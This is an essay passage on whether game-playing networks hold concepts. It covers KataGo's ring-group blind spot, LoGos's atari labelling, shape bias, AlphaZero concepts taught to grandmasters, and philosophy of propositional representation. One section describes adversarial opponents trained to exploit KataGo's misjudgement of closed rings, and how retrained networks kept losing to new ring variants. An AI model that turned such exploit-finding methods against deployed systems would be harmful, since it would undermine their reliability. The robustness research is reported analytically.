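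They also found that the program started to pass the tests before the probes improved, and that it passed earlier with search than the policy network did alone. They conclude that the search discovers concepts first, and that the network then absorbs them by learning to match the search's choices. However, a search can pass a forced test without any concept of a bridge. If White threatens to win on the next move, the search can find the reply that does not lose by trying each one. The search may therefore discover only good moves in many separate positions, and the general pattern may form only when the network has to predict all those moves with one set of weights.

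### Large rings of stones

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, made serious errors in evaluating one kind of group. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games when KataGo ran at a setting much stronger than the best human players, but it otherwise played poorly and lost to amateurs.

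The opponent led KataGo to form a large group of stones connected in a closed ring, then captured all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Far more search reduced the problem, but KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games with ten million tries per move in its tree search. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, so the weakness does not depend on one network or one memorised sequence of moves.

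KataGo's author, David Wu, described a controlled test in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*. He edited many of the misjudged positions so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself in a ring but still enclosed the group inside, and the misjudgement went away. Whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside made no difference. The closed ring itself therefore seems to cause the error.

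Wu suggests that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works only on groups without large rings. In KataGo's design at the time, each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. The network could add each stone's liberties to the count arriving from one side and pass the total on to the other side. This gives roughly the right answer on a line of stones. But if a ring of 20 stones is in atari, with one liberty left, the count goes round three times in 60 steps and reaches 3 by including the same liberty each time. Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening, and estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Self-play would then do little to train the network to use a more complicated method.

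The activations fit this account loosely. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of units in layer 26 differed strongly. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed mostly the same units. So the network registers some difference between a ring and a broken ring, but that difference could itself be the inflated count.

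KataGo correctly judges whether groups are alive in far more positions than it could have memorised. But it seems to rely on a substitute for the concept "alive" that fails when the stones form a large ring. One participant in the same discussion called this substitute a flawed approximation of the concept. A person who knows that capture depends on filling the last liberty can apply this to a ring as easily as to a line, even if they have never seen a ring before.

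### What retraining fixed

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. The table gives the results from Wang and colleagues and from a follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024).

| KataGo network | Opponent | KataGo's tries per move | Games KataGo lost |
|---|---|---|---|
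| 2022, before retraining | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | original | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | trained further | 65,536 | 56% |

Retraining worked well against the opponent it targeted, but each time a new opponent found another version of the ring that still worked. Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and its opponent in turn against each other for nine rounds. The final network still lost 42% of its games to the last opponent, even with 65,536 tries per move. Every opponent in the series used a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. People find these differences minor and all the versions about equally easy to handle, but the differences evidently affected the network's play a great deal. The network seems to have learned to deal with several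 kinds of ring without learning the general rule that covers them.

The final network showed some progress. One separately trained opponent beat it in 81% of games when the network had 512 tries per move, but in only 4% when it had 4,096. With enough varied examples, retraining might eventually close the gap.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the failure comes from a design that passes information only between neighbouring points. They trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, in which any point can exchange information with any other in a single layer. It reached the level of top professionals with enough search, but lost 78% of its games to an opponent adapted to it, which again used rings. A transformer could still learn to count liberties step by step, so this result does not rule out Wu's counting error. But it shows that the failure can occur without the neighbour-to-neighbour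 design, and makes the rarity of rings in self-play a more likely cause.

They conclude that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature" that amateurs learn easily. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, since a network could represent the ring and still evaluate its safety incorrectly. Another of their opponents exposed an error of that kind by repeatedly getting KataGo to give up two stones to capture one back, although the rules forbade the recapture. KataGo had trained under those rules, and its input marks the moves they forbid.

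KataGo itself moved to transformer networks in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks on circular groups, and the earlier transformer's results are a reason not to assume that the weakness is gone. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated Go Magic interview, still lists circular groups among the things that are hard for Go programs.

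### One stone moved: atari and sente

Language models that play Go can also name Go concepts, so researchers can compare a model's words with its moves. The model LoGos recommends moves and explains them in English or Chinese. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), strong amateurs judged 96.5% of its moves accurate but only 55.6% of its explanations correct, and the model sometimes misused Go terms.

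*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, from October 2026, tested a version of LoGos with 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it further on 9,398 moves, each with a term, an estimated chance of winning and a human comment. They then built 1,000 pairs of positions from professional games. In the first position of each pair, one move puts an enemy group in atari, and the opponent has to answer. In the second, one stone is in a different place, which gives the group an extra liberty, so the same move is no longer atari. The model labelled the move in each position separately.

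| Label when the move is atari | Label when it is not | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| atari | atari | 58.1% |
| atari | another term | 14.6% |
| another term | atari | 1.5% |
| another term | another term | 25.8% |

Only the second row is correct. Tossing a coin for each position would get 25% of the pairs right. The model did worse because it gave the same kind of answer to both positions in 84% of pairs, since the two look almost identical. In the other 16%, its answer changed in the right direction nine times out of ten. The model is therefore slightly sensitive to the stone that matters, but usually not enough to change the label. It also recognised atari less often for larger groups, 58.0% of the time for groups of five or more stones compared with 69.8% for groups of two, perhaps because it fails to identify which stones are connected.

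The researchers also compared the model's estimated chance of winning after the move with its estimate for a better or equally good move elsewhere. In the positions where the move was not atari, playing elsewhere was much better. Yet when the model wrongly labelled the move as atari, its estimates favoured that move in 90.8% of the cases where they clearly favoured one option, compared with 50.0% when it correctly chose another label. In another 500 positions, the move was atari but not sente, because the threatened stones were worth less than a move elsewhere and the opponent could ignore the threat. Here the estimates favoured the move in 73.1% of clear cases when the model labelled it atari and 26.3% when it did not.

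The 90.8% figure comes from only about 65 positions and the 50.0% figure from about 22. The researchers counted a preference as clear only if one move's estimate was above 50% and the other's below, and the model usually rated both moves close to 0% or both close to 100%. The researchers say they have found an association, not a cause. The word "atari" may lead the model to overrate the move, or some feature of the position, such as a group that looks short of liberties, may produce both the label and the preference.

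They also point out that estimated chances of winning are a poor way to isolate what a model understands about a local position. Because they tested only one model after one course of training, they cannot tell whether its errors come from the original model, the added examples or the training method.

The model may also have the right concept but get the board position wrong. *TsuGO* (2026) examined language models' wrong answers to problems about whether groups live or die. The models rarely lacked the vocabulary, and more often never considered the right line of play, accepted a weak one, or lost track of stones and liberties. LoGos received the current board as a grid of numbers along with the list of moves, so it did not have to reconstruct the position, but it still had to follow connected stones across the grid. Asking it to list the group's liberties before naming the move would help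 distinguish a mistake about the board from a mistake about atari.

### Shape against texture

Image researchers build a similar test by setting two properties against each other. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used a program that transfers the texture of one picture to another, to produce, for example, the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The shape bias of a network is

shape bias = *S* / (*S* + *T*),

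where *S* is the number of pictures it labels by shape and *T* the number it labels by texture. If a network labels 30 out of 100 pictures by shape, 50 by texture and 20 as something else entirely, its shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5%. People mostly go by shape, whereas the usual networks of the time went mostly by texture.

The preference for texture depends a good deal on training. Texture alone is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, so training on them does little to teach a network shapes. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in the training pictures with those of random paintings, the networks' shape bias rose almost to the human level. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) found a higher shape bias in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. By 2023 the largest models had come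 close to the human level. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, compared with 96% for people.

A network can have a human-like shape bias without making human-like errors. Tuli and colleagues also compared the categories that people mix up with those that networks mix up, and the older network's confusions were closer to people's than the transformers' were. Blurring and recolouring the training pictures raised the older network's shape bias but made its errors less like people's. The formula for shape bias leaves out every picture that a network labels by neither shape nor texture, and these include most of the mistakes.

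### Mistakes and different concepts

People misapply concepts too. Tryphon overlooked the cut in the wall, but nobody in the thread concluded that Tryphon did not know what thickness was. So a single error, or even a recurring one, is not enough to show that a network lacks a concept.

A network can also compute the right answer internally and still output a wrong one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes chess puzzles where a network's middle layers find the winning move but its final output is a different move. The researchers traced this to a learned preference for safe play. When they changed the activations to weaken that preference, the network solved most of these puzzles. Nobody seems to have looked for a similar conflict in KataGo's judgement of rings.

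People and KataGo differ most in how they respond to correction. Tryphon accepted the criticism after a few replies, and a novice can learn to handle rings from a short explanation. KataGo still lost to new rings after training on a great many games that contained them. The comparison is a little unfair because KataGo cannot learn from verbal explanations, but its losses to new rings are still evidence that it represents live groups less generally than human players do.

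The other reply is that the network is applying a different concept correctly. This is quite plausible for texture. Nothing in ImageNet's labels determines what a cat-shaped thing with elephant skin should be called, and a network that sorts things by their surfaces may do so consistently. It is less convincing for KataGo. Its errors about rings are systematic enough to suggest a concept of its own, something like "has many liberties when counted along the stones". But the network uses this concept to predict who will win, and it predicts wrongly. The error is an error by the standard of its own training, whatever name one gives the concept. For the dead cells in Hex the opposite holds, since filling one in a game that is already won breaks no standard that the training set. (Philosophers disagree about whether training can set such a standard at all.)

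The language model may also have replaced the sharp concept of atari with a vaguer one, such as "leaves a group short of liberties". It would then often apply the label "atari" when a group has two liberties left as well as when it has one, and so would usually give that answer for both positions in a pair. This could be tested with positions in which the same group has one, two, three or four liberties left after the move. If the model is using the vaguer concept, the share of "atari" labels should fall gradually as liberties increase, instead of dropping at two.

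Tests of this kind need a correct answer, so researchers choose sharp concepts or remove the doubtful cases from vague ones. The test for sente used only positions where ignoring the atari gained the opponent at least four points according to KataGo, or where playing the atari first lost the player no more than two. This left out the positions in between, which strong players would probably disagree about most.

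## Teaching AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts to grandmasters

Most of the experiments described so far looked in a network for concepts that people already have words for, such as "atari" or "striped". In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that nobody had named, and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters. McGrath and colleagues had already found many human concepts in AlphaZero, and Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether it also had concepts that people lack. The final results appeared in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

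### A unit of knowledge

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. They use "knowledge" to mean information that helps with some task, and "unit" to mean that the information includes nothing irrelevant. Someone who has grasped the concept of a beak, for example, can use it to find the beaks of unfamiliar birds. The definition suggests that a concept can be tested by having one player teach it to another and seeing whether the second player can then use it to solve new problems.

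This sense of "concept" differs slightly from the usual one. "Castle early" would count as a unit of knowledge, although it is advice and does not group things as the same kind, but a way of sorting positions that never helped anyone choose a move would not.

### Searching for a vector

The researchers looked for concepts that give a reason for a plan. If the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search ends up preferring has more of some concept than the weaker lines do, that concept may explain the preference. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activation vector of one layer after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ the vector after *t* moves of a weaker line. The method finds the vector *v* that minimises

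‖*v*‖₁ = Σᵢ |*v*ᵢ|  such that  *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻  for every *t* up to *T*,

where *T* is the length of the line. ‖*v*‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, and keeping it small makes *v* sparse, like the earlier probes of AlphaZero. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reverse the inequality. They discard pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

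Suppose a layer has two units, and after one move the preferred line gives (3, 1) and the weaker line gives (1, 2). Taken literally, the condition allows *v* = (0, 0), which has the smallest norm but represents nothing, so the example needs a margin. If *v* · *z* must be at least 1 higher on the preferred line, the best vector is (0.5, 0). It gives 1.5 for the preferred position and 0.5 for the weaker one, and it does not use the second unit. Suppose that after two moves the preferred line gives (2, 4) and the weaker line gives (1, 2). The vector (0.5, 0) then gives 1 and 0.5, a difference of less than 1, so the best vector becomes (0.6, 0.2). It gives 2 for both preferred positions and 1 for both weaker ones.

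In AlphaZero the vector is much less constrained. One of the two layers the researchers searched has 16,384 units, but comparing a line of ten moves with six weaker lines gives at most 60 conditions. A great many vectors will meet them all without representing anything that recurs in other games. Adding weaker lines that branch off at later moves helps, but most of the selection happens afterwards.

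The conditions also only require one line of play to have more of the concept than another. They do not set a level at which a position starts to have it. As with a probe's scores, this is consistent with concepts being graded but is not evidence that they are.

### Which candidates survived

To favour concepts that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They then applied two filters.

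The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each vector they collected prototypes, positions where the preferred line has more of the concept than a weaker line at every step. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. For the concepts they show, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

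This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The article gives that figure together with the rule for choosing the student, so it is unclear how many candidates were removed because no suitable student existed and how many because the student failed to learn.

As a control, the researchers trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. But the student trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the student trained on random positions. The student may therefore have learned more about chess in general from the prototypes, as well as the one concept.

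The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions of each set of activations. They kept a vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than the same number from human games, for every number of directions they compared. This removed a further 27.1%, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

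There was some reason to expect new concepts in the layers they searched. In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, while positions from human games spanned 7,857. The human games were very slightly more varied in the raw board input, so the difference arises inside the network. Both of the layers searched are near the end of the network, and Lomasov and colleagues found human concepts hardest to read in the late layers of another chess network.

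However, the filter compares a concept with human games, and people do not play every idea they understand. An idea that grandmasters know but consider unsound would be rare in their games and could pass as new.

### Four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were current or former holders of a world championship title. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they looked for the best continuation in each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines that AlphaZero preferred. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned four puzzles per concept to each of the first and third phases, and counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

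| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| all | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

One puzzle shows the kind of idea the grandmasters had to find. White needs to bring out a bishop, and the grandmaster put it on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero plays it to g5 first. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then goes to e3 anyway, but the pawn move weakens the cover in front of Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. This sacrifice leaves White better off if the pawn is on h6 but loses otherwise.

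In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares White to push a pawn from in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this move too, but improved from zero out of four on the concept's puzzles before the teaching to two out of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces.

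The players called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and said some were "something new" or "not natural". One found the positions very complicated, even for a grandmaster trying to work out a plan.

### How much they learned

Altogether, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% after it. The first grandmaster accounts for five of the eleven extra solutions. Without that player, the rise is from 33% to 49%, which could be luck with so few puzzles.

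Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average would have a standard error of at least about 0.3. Even with a standard error of 0.3, the average would be clearly above zero. But if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The researchers call the study only a proof of concept.

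The article also reports no control group for the grandmasters. The student network was compared with one that learned from random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero lines before the final test. This matters because after seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move was wrong, a player may look harder for an unnatural one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think players at this level are less prone to it because they look for hidden ideas all the time. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the first grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves at the start. A better design would teach each player two concepts and test that player on four. A gain on only the two studied concepts would be hard to attribute to a general change of attitude.

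The article also does not describe editing AlphaZero's activations along these vectors, so it remains open whether the network uses them to choose its plans.

### Examples in place of a definition

The grandmasters received no name or definition for any concept, and no hint of what its puzzles had in common. Chess teachers also often use sets of puzzles on one theme, although they usually name the theme. If the grandmasters learned the concepts, they learned them much as Go players seem to learn thickness, by seeing positions and judging new ones.

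However, any four example positions have many things in common, so Räz's objection to concept vectors applies here too. A grandmaster who improved may have learned AlphaZero's concept, a similar one, or a habit that happens to work on the same puzzles. The test cannot distinguish these because players only had to find a move, which they can also do by calculation, and did not have to say which positions belong together. Researchers could mix new prototypes of a taught concept with equally difficult positions from other concepts and ask the players to sort them. They could include positions that only just meet the conditions for *v* as borderline cases. If the players hesitated most over those, the graded quantity in the network would match a graded judgement in people.

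When the players did describe the ideas, they used familiar terms. One explained that the quiet queen move stops a knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn and helps a later pawn advance. The researchers also fitted a graph of relations between concepts, which linked this concept to two that chess players know well, control of space and recapturing. The concept may therefore be a new combination of old ideas. Schut and colleagues reply that any description in existing language will sound like existing concepts, and that a truly new one may need a new word. This is a fair point, but it means that descriptions can't do much to show whether a concept is new. The claim that people lacked the concept then rests mostly on the novelty filter and on very strong players having missed the moves.

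### What Go players learned after 2016

Go players have learned from programs on a much larger scale and under less controlled conditions. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that surprised spectators, the 37th of the second game. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017) argued that such a program's knowledge is entirely implicit and that people can extract it only by playing against the program. But from 2017 players could also run strong programs themselves and see what moves they would choose in any position.

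Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to score 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, and their new moves got better. On the researchers' quality index, the move that made a game different from every earlier one was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves before strong Go programs arrived, and about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

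Professionals might have memorised the programs' moves without understanding them, so Shin and colleagues looked at cases where memory would be of little use:

- About 60% of professional moves differ from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games have left every recorded sequence.
- Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from the line that KataGo recommends.

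Players evidently learned something that carries over to new positions, but it was not necessarily a new concept. They may have kept all their old concepts and weighted them differently, for example by valuing territory in the corners more and influence less.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study that included something close to a control group: Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it likely that the programs caused the improvement, but it does not show what the players learned from them.

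Human Go players had apparently found much of what there was to find in the opening before programs surpassed them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves shifted abruptly in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Players had changed their openings far more in the early twentieth century. Programs that learned without any human games also ended up with openings that people already played. This history suggests that Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, was too pessimistic when he concluded, after losing 3–0 to a later AlphaGo in 2017, that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

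The two findings are compatible because the first two moves are a coarse measure. A game can begin traditionally and still contain a new idea at move 12. Shin and colleagues would count that idea, but most of Beheim's measures would miss it. If Go programs have concepts that people lacked, these are probably more about how to continue a familiar opening or judge a local fight than about how to begin.

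### Knowing everything the program knows

In *Challenge*, Daniel Filan (2021) set the far more ambitious goal of knowing everything that the best Go program knows about Go. Filan saw this as a concrete step towards understanding what advanced networks compute. In the discussion, the reader weathersystems saw no difference between having this knowledge and being able to play the program on even terms. Filan thought that full knowledge would probably allow an even game, apart from the program's ability to do more computation. But a person could also play an even game without knowing everything the program knows, because different knowledge might be just as good.

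Tree search makes the goal harder to define. If KataGo finds a move only after thousands of tries, its network did not contain that move beforehand, so someone who understood every direction in the network's activations would still have to search for it. One participant in the same discussion proposed a "lazy" sense of knowing, in which a question-answering system could correctly explain any game, move, position or principle as the program understands it, though the participant did not expect to be able to know all of it at once.

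The chess study comes closer to the lazy kind of knowledge, but without the explanations. Its method can produce a vector and a set of puzzles for one concept at a time. If each of the 8,269 dimensions in layer 19 were a concept that took an hour to learn, learning them all would take about four years of full-time work, though the number of dimensions is only a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. A player could spend four years on this, but the grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles after their lessons, and nobody tested how much they remembered later.

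Whether the goal is possible depends partly on what networks learn. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of any network that generalises. They argue that explaining networks from the inside would be hopeless without this conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The grandmasters' results support it only mildly, because the filters had already selected concepts that a weaker player could learn from examples. The support is also limited because a grandmaster who finds the right move in a new puzzle, but cannot say what that puzzle shares with earlier ones, has learned something but not an explanation.

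## Whether these representations are non-propositional

A player may be unable to put an idea into words because the idea is not structured like a statement, or only because nobody has found the words yet. Similarly, an ordinary Go network has no output for "thick", but its activations might still contain something like the statement that this group is thick, or something more like a picture of the board. The findings so far do not show which, because a representation can be spread over thousands of units and vary by degrees and still have one part for the group and another for its thickness. Vagueness does not show which either, because an ordinary statement can contain a vague word, as when Tryphon called the wall thick.

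### Four tests

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, lists six features of sentences and finds that maps, animal signals and brain states often have some of them without the others. A representation can therefore be more or less like a sentence. Four tests cover most of what matters here:

1. Can it be true or false? "Layla runs" can, but "Layla" on its own cannot.
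2. Does it have separate parts for a thing and for a property of that thing? Something also has to join the parts. A visual system that registers blue, green, a circle and a triangle must still represent which shape has which colour.
3. Can the parts recombine freely? Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from 1982, requires this of concepts. Anyone who can think that Layla runs and that Omar sleeps can also think that Layla sleeps. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought has a similar property, systematicity: whoever can think that Black surrounds White can also think that White surrounds Black.
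4. Can the system negate it or use it in an inference? Shea treats this as a further condition, because a system might join things and properties freely and still have nothing that works like "not".

### Accurate maps and "kill humans"

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes conceptual interpretability, the task of identifying which concepts an AI system is using, from propositional interpretability, the task of identifying which propositions it represents and whether it represents them as beliefs, goals or something else. The concepts "kill" and "humans" may both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans", so identifying the concepts is not enough to identify the proposition. Nor is identifying the proposition enough to tell a belief from a goal, since a system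 could represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about.

Most of the methods described so far find concepts rather than propositions. A record of which sparse-autoencoder features are active at each moment would be like a list of words without grammar. The Sokoban experiments came closer to finding a propositional attitude, because changing the network's representation of a box's route changed where the player pushed the box, as one would expect if the representation were a plan.

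Chalmers holds that a network can have propositional attitudes without having sentence-like structure. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings is not built like a sentence, but it can be right or wrong about where things are, and a theorist can describe its content as a set of possible worlds or as a spatial structure. Chalmers counts such maps and images as "generalized propositional attitudes", and extends the term even to a thermostat, which represents one temperature and has another as its goal.

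On this view, being true or false does not clearly separate statements from images and feelings for a position. Nearly everything passes this first test in some form, because a state that could not be wrong would hardly represent anything. A street map and a long list of sentences about the same streets may even rule out exactly the same possibilities, but they differ in how they are put together, which only the other three tests cover. Shea likewise distinguishes a thin sense of "propositional", which requires only truth or falsity, from a stronger one that requires the structure of a sentence. Chalmers's category is useful for asking what a system takes to be the case, but it is too broad to show whether a Go network's grasp of a position resembles a sentence.

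The table applies the tests to four cases.

| Representation | True or false? | Separate parts? | Free recombination? | Negation and inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" direction in an image classifier | accurate or not | no | no | no |
| Go network's estimate of who will win | accurate or not | no | no | only with tree search |
| Othello-GPT's board | yes | perhaps squares and their states | only squares and their states | no known "not", but legal moves follow from it |
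| a language model's record of a text | yes | yes | over a wide range | clear in its text, less clear in its activations |

### The cat direction and the estimate of a position

Vervet monkeys have a different alarm call for each of three kinds of predator. A call is a mistake if no such predator is nearby, so it passes the first test. But the call has no separate parts that stand for the animal and for its being nearby. A "cat" direction is much the same. A high value for a picture of a fox is an error, at least by the standard of the network's training, but no part of the direction stands for the particular animal in the picture.

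Suppose a layer has one activation vector for the whole image, with directions for "black", "white", "cat" and "dog". A picture of a black cat and a white dog activates all four, and so does a picture of a white cat and a black dog, so knowing which directions are active isn't enough to tell which animal is black. The network could add a direction for "black cat", but it would then need another one for every combination. Networks that keep a vector for each patch, as DINOv2 does, can more easily represent the difference, since "black" and "cat" can both be high in the same patch. This links properties to places in the picture, but not yet to an animal that remains the same animal when it moves.

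Every activation vector has a value, possibly zero, along each direction in activation space, so one direction cannot occur without the others. Shea describes a similar case in macaque monkeys that were judging moving coloured dots. Activity in their prefrontal cortex varied along one dimension with the dots' colour and along another with their motion. Each value could be right or wrong by itself, but the activity did not represent either feature as a property of the other.

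The cat direction also fails the test for negation. A value near zero could mean that there is no cat or that the picture is too dark to tell. A researcher can subtract the vector for "cat", but none of the experiments on image classifiers described here found a single operation inside the network that turns "cat", "striped" and "round" into their opposites.

A Go network can estimate Black's chance of winning with a single number, such as 0.7. The number has no separate parts for Black and for winning, and the network cannot rearrange it into an estimate of whether White's corner group will live. The possible values are ordered, and similar values stand for similar contents, as in a honeybee's dance, where the number of waggles indicates how far away the nectar is. Chalmers would call the estimate a credence, a degree of belief in the proposition that Black will win, but that proposition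 comes from the people who designed the network's output.

The activations in the middle of a Go network could have more structure, since many designs keep a set of units for every point of the board. The network could represent atari at one place and thickness at another, just as an image model's patches can link "black" to "cat". The probes for players' terms could not detect this, because they predicted only whether a reviewer had used the word "thickness" about a position. They did not distinguish a thick white group facing a weak black one from the reverse.

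### A board of "mine" and "theirs"

Othello-GPT's internal board is a better candidate for a propositional representation. When researchers edited the network's activations to represent a different board, its predicted moves changed as the rules require. The edited board is also false of the game that the network has read. Chalmers accepts that the network in effect has attitudes to propositions, such as the proposition that there is a black disc on e4.

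It is less clear whether the representation of "e4 is mine" has separate parts. The linear probes supply one vector for each of the three states of each square, or 192 in all. If the vectors for "mine" on different squares share a component, that component could stand for "mine" and the rest for the square. If they are unrelated, each of the 64 vectors for "mine" is more like an alarm call, a single signal without parts. The edits could have succeeded in either case, because the researchers always used each square's own vector.

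The edits worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network can combine the states in ways it has not encountered. But it can combine only squares with the three states. Nothing suggests that it could use the same structure to represent that e4 is next to e5 or that e4 is worth more than e5. Shea finds this limit in maps generally. The distance between two points on a map represents the distance between two places, so it cannot also show which place is richer. In a sentence, the same grammar can join the names of any two towns with "is near", "is richer than" or "once traded with".

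A sentence can also leave facts unspecified in ways that a board cannot. Suppose a player knows that exactly one of e4 and e5 is "mine", but not which. If the network has only a separate value for each square, the best values it can assign are 0.5 and 0.5. Treated as independent probabilities, these imply a 25% chance that both squares are mine and a 25% chance that neither is, though the player knows that neither case is possible. To represent "one or the other, but not both", the network would have to represent the two squares jointly. Othello-GPT has little need to do this, since the list of moves always determines the whole board.

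The network gets from the board to the legal moves, which resembles an inference. A person who knows the rule applies the same reasoning to every line of discs. A network might do so too, or it might have learned many separate connections between particular arrangements and particular moves.

### Steps that depend on their subject

Shea makes this difference precise in *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*. A computational step is content-specific if it leads to correct results only because of what the particular input and output represent. Moving from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is such a step if the thinker makes it directly, because it relies on facts about dogs and doesn't help with inferences about parrots. The other kind of step works the same way whatever the subject. For example, "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" entail "Abe flies",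 and the inference still holds if sparrows, flying and Abe are replaced with anything else.

Shea argues that the steps from layer to layer in an ordinary image network are mostly content-specific: a particular arrangement of edges leads to a particular shape. Learning which pictures to call "train" teaches the network almost nothing about which to call "cherry". Shea's claim concerns the patterns of activation, which represent edges and shapes. It does not concern the kind of sum that every unit performs, or the general rules of arithmetic followed by the computer that runs the network. On this view, a basic network resembles a very large collection of steps like the one from dogs to barking.

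People use concepts in both kinds of step. Certain shapes, colours and textures lead a person to think "that's a cat", and Shea considers image networks a good model of this. The person can then use the same concept in reasoning that would work equally well with any other concept. Shea thinks much of the power of human thought comes from concepts that link the two kinds of step.

The argument over Tryphon's wall illustrates this link. A player looks at some stones and recognizes them as thick, which takes long experience of Go positions. The player then recalls that one should not use thickness to make territory, and concludes that this applies to the wall. Someone who had never seen a Go board could draw that conclusion from the two premises. The probes and edits provide some evidence that Go and chess networks do something like the recognition, but none that a network can also use its representation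 of thickness in the inference.

Tree search adds steps of the general kind to a Go program. AlphaGo's programmers gave it the rules of the game, so it could work out which position follows from any move. Shea describes such a component as using explicit representations of how its environment works and often processing them with general procedures. The search stores the positions it reaches, along with the results found beyond each one, and uses a single formula to choose between moves. If two moves exchanged all their stored numbers, the search would swap how it treats them, whatever the moves do on the board. By contrast, the network's probability for a move depends on having learned what such positions tend to require.

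Each stored record also has separate parts, a position and an estimate of its value, and the search can compare any of them. This is closer to a set of statements than anything in the network's single estimate. The search can therefore show that Black's cut works against this wall, although the network rated the wall as safe. But this result applies to one position and doesn't establish a general claim, such as that walls with cutting points are not thick. The search's generality also makes it slower, because it has to examine thousands of positions where the network alone needs one pass.

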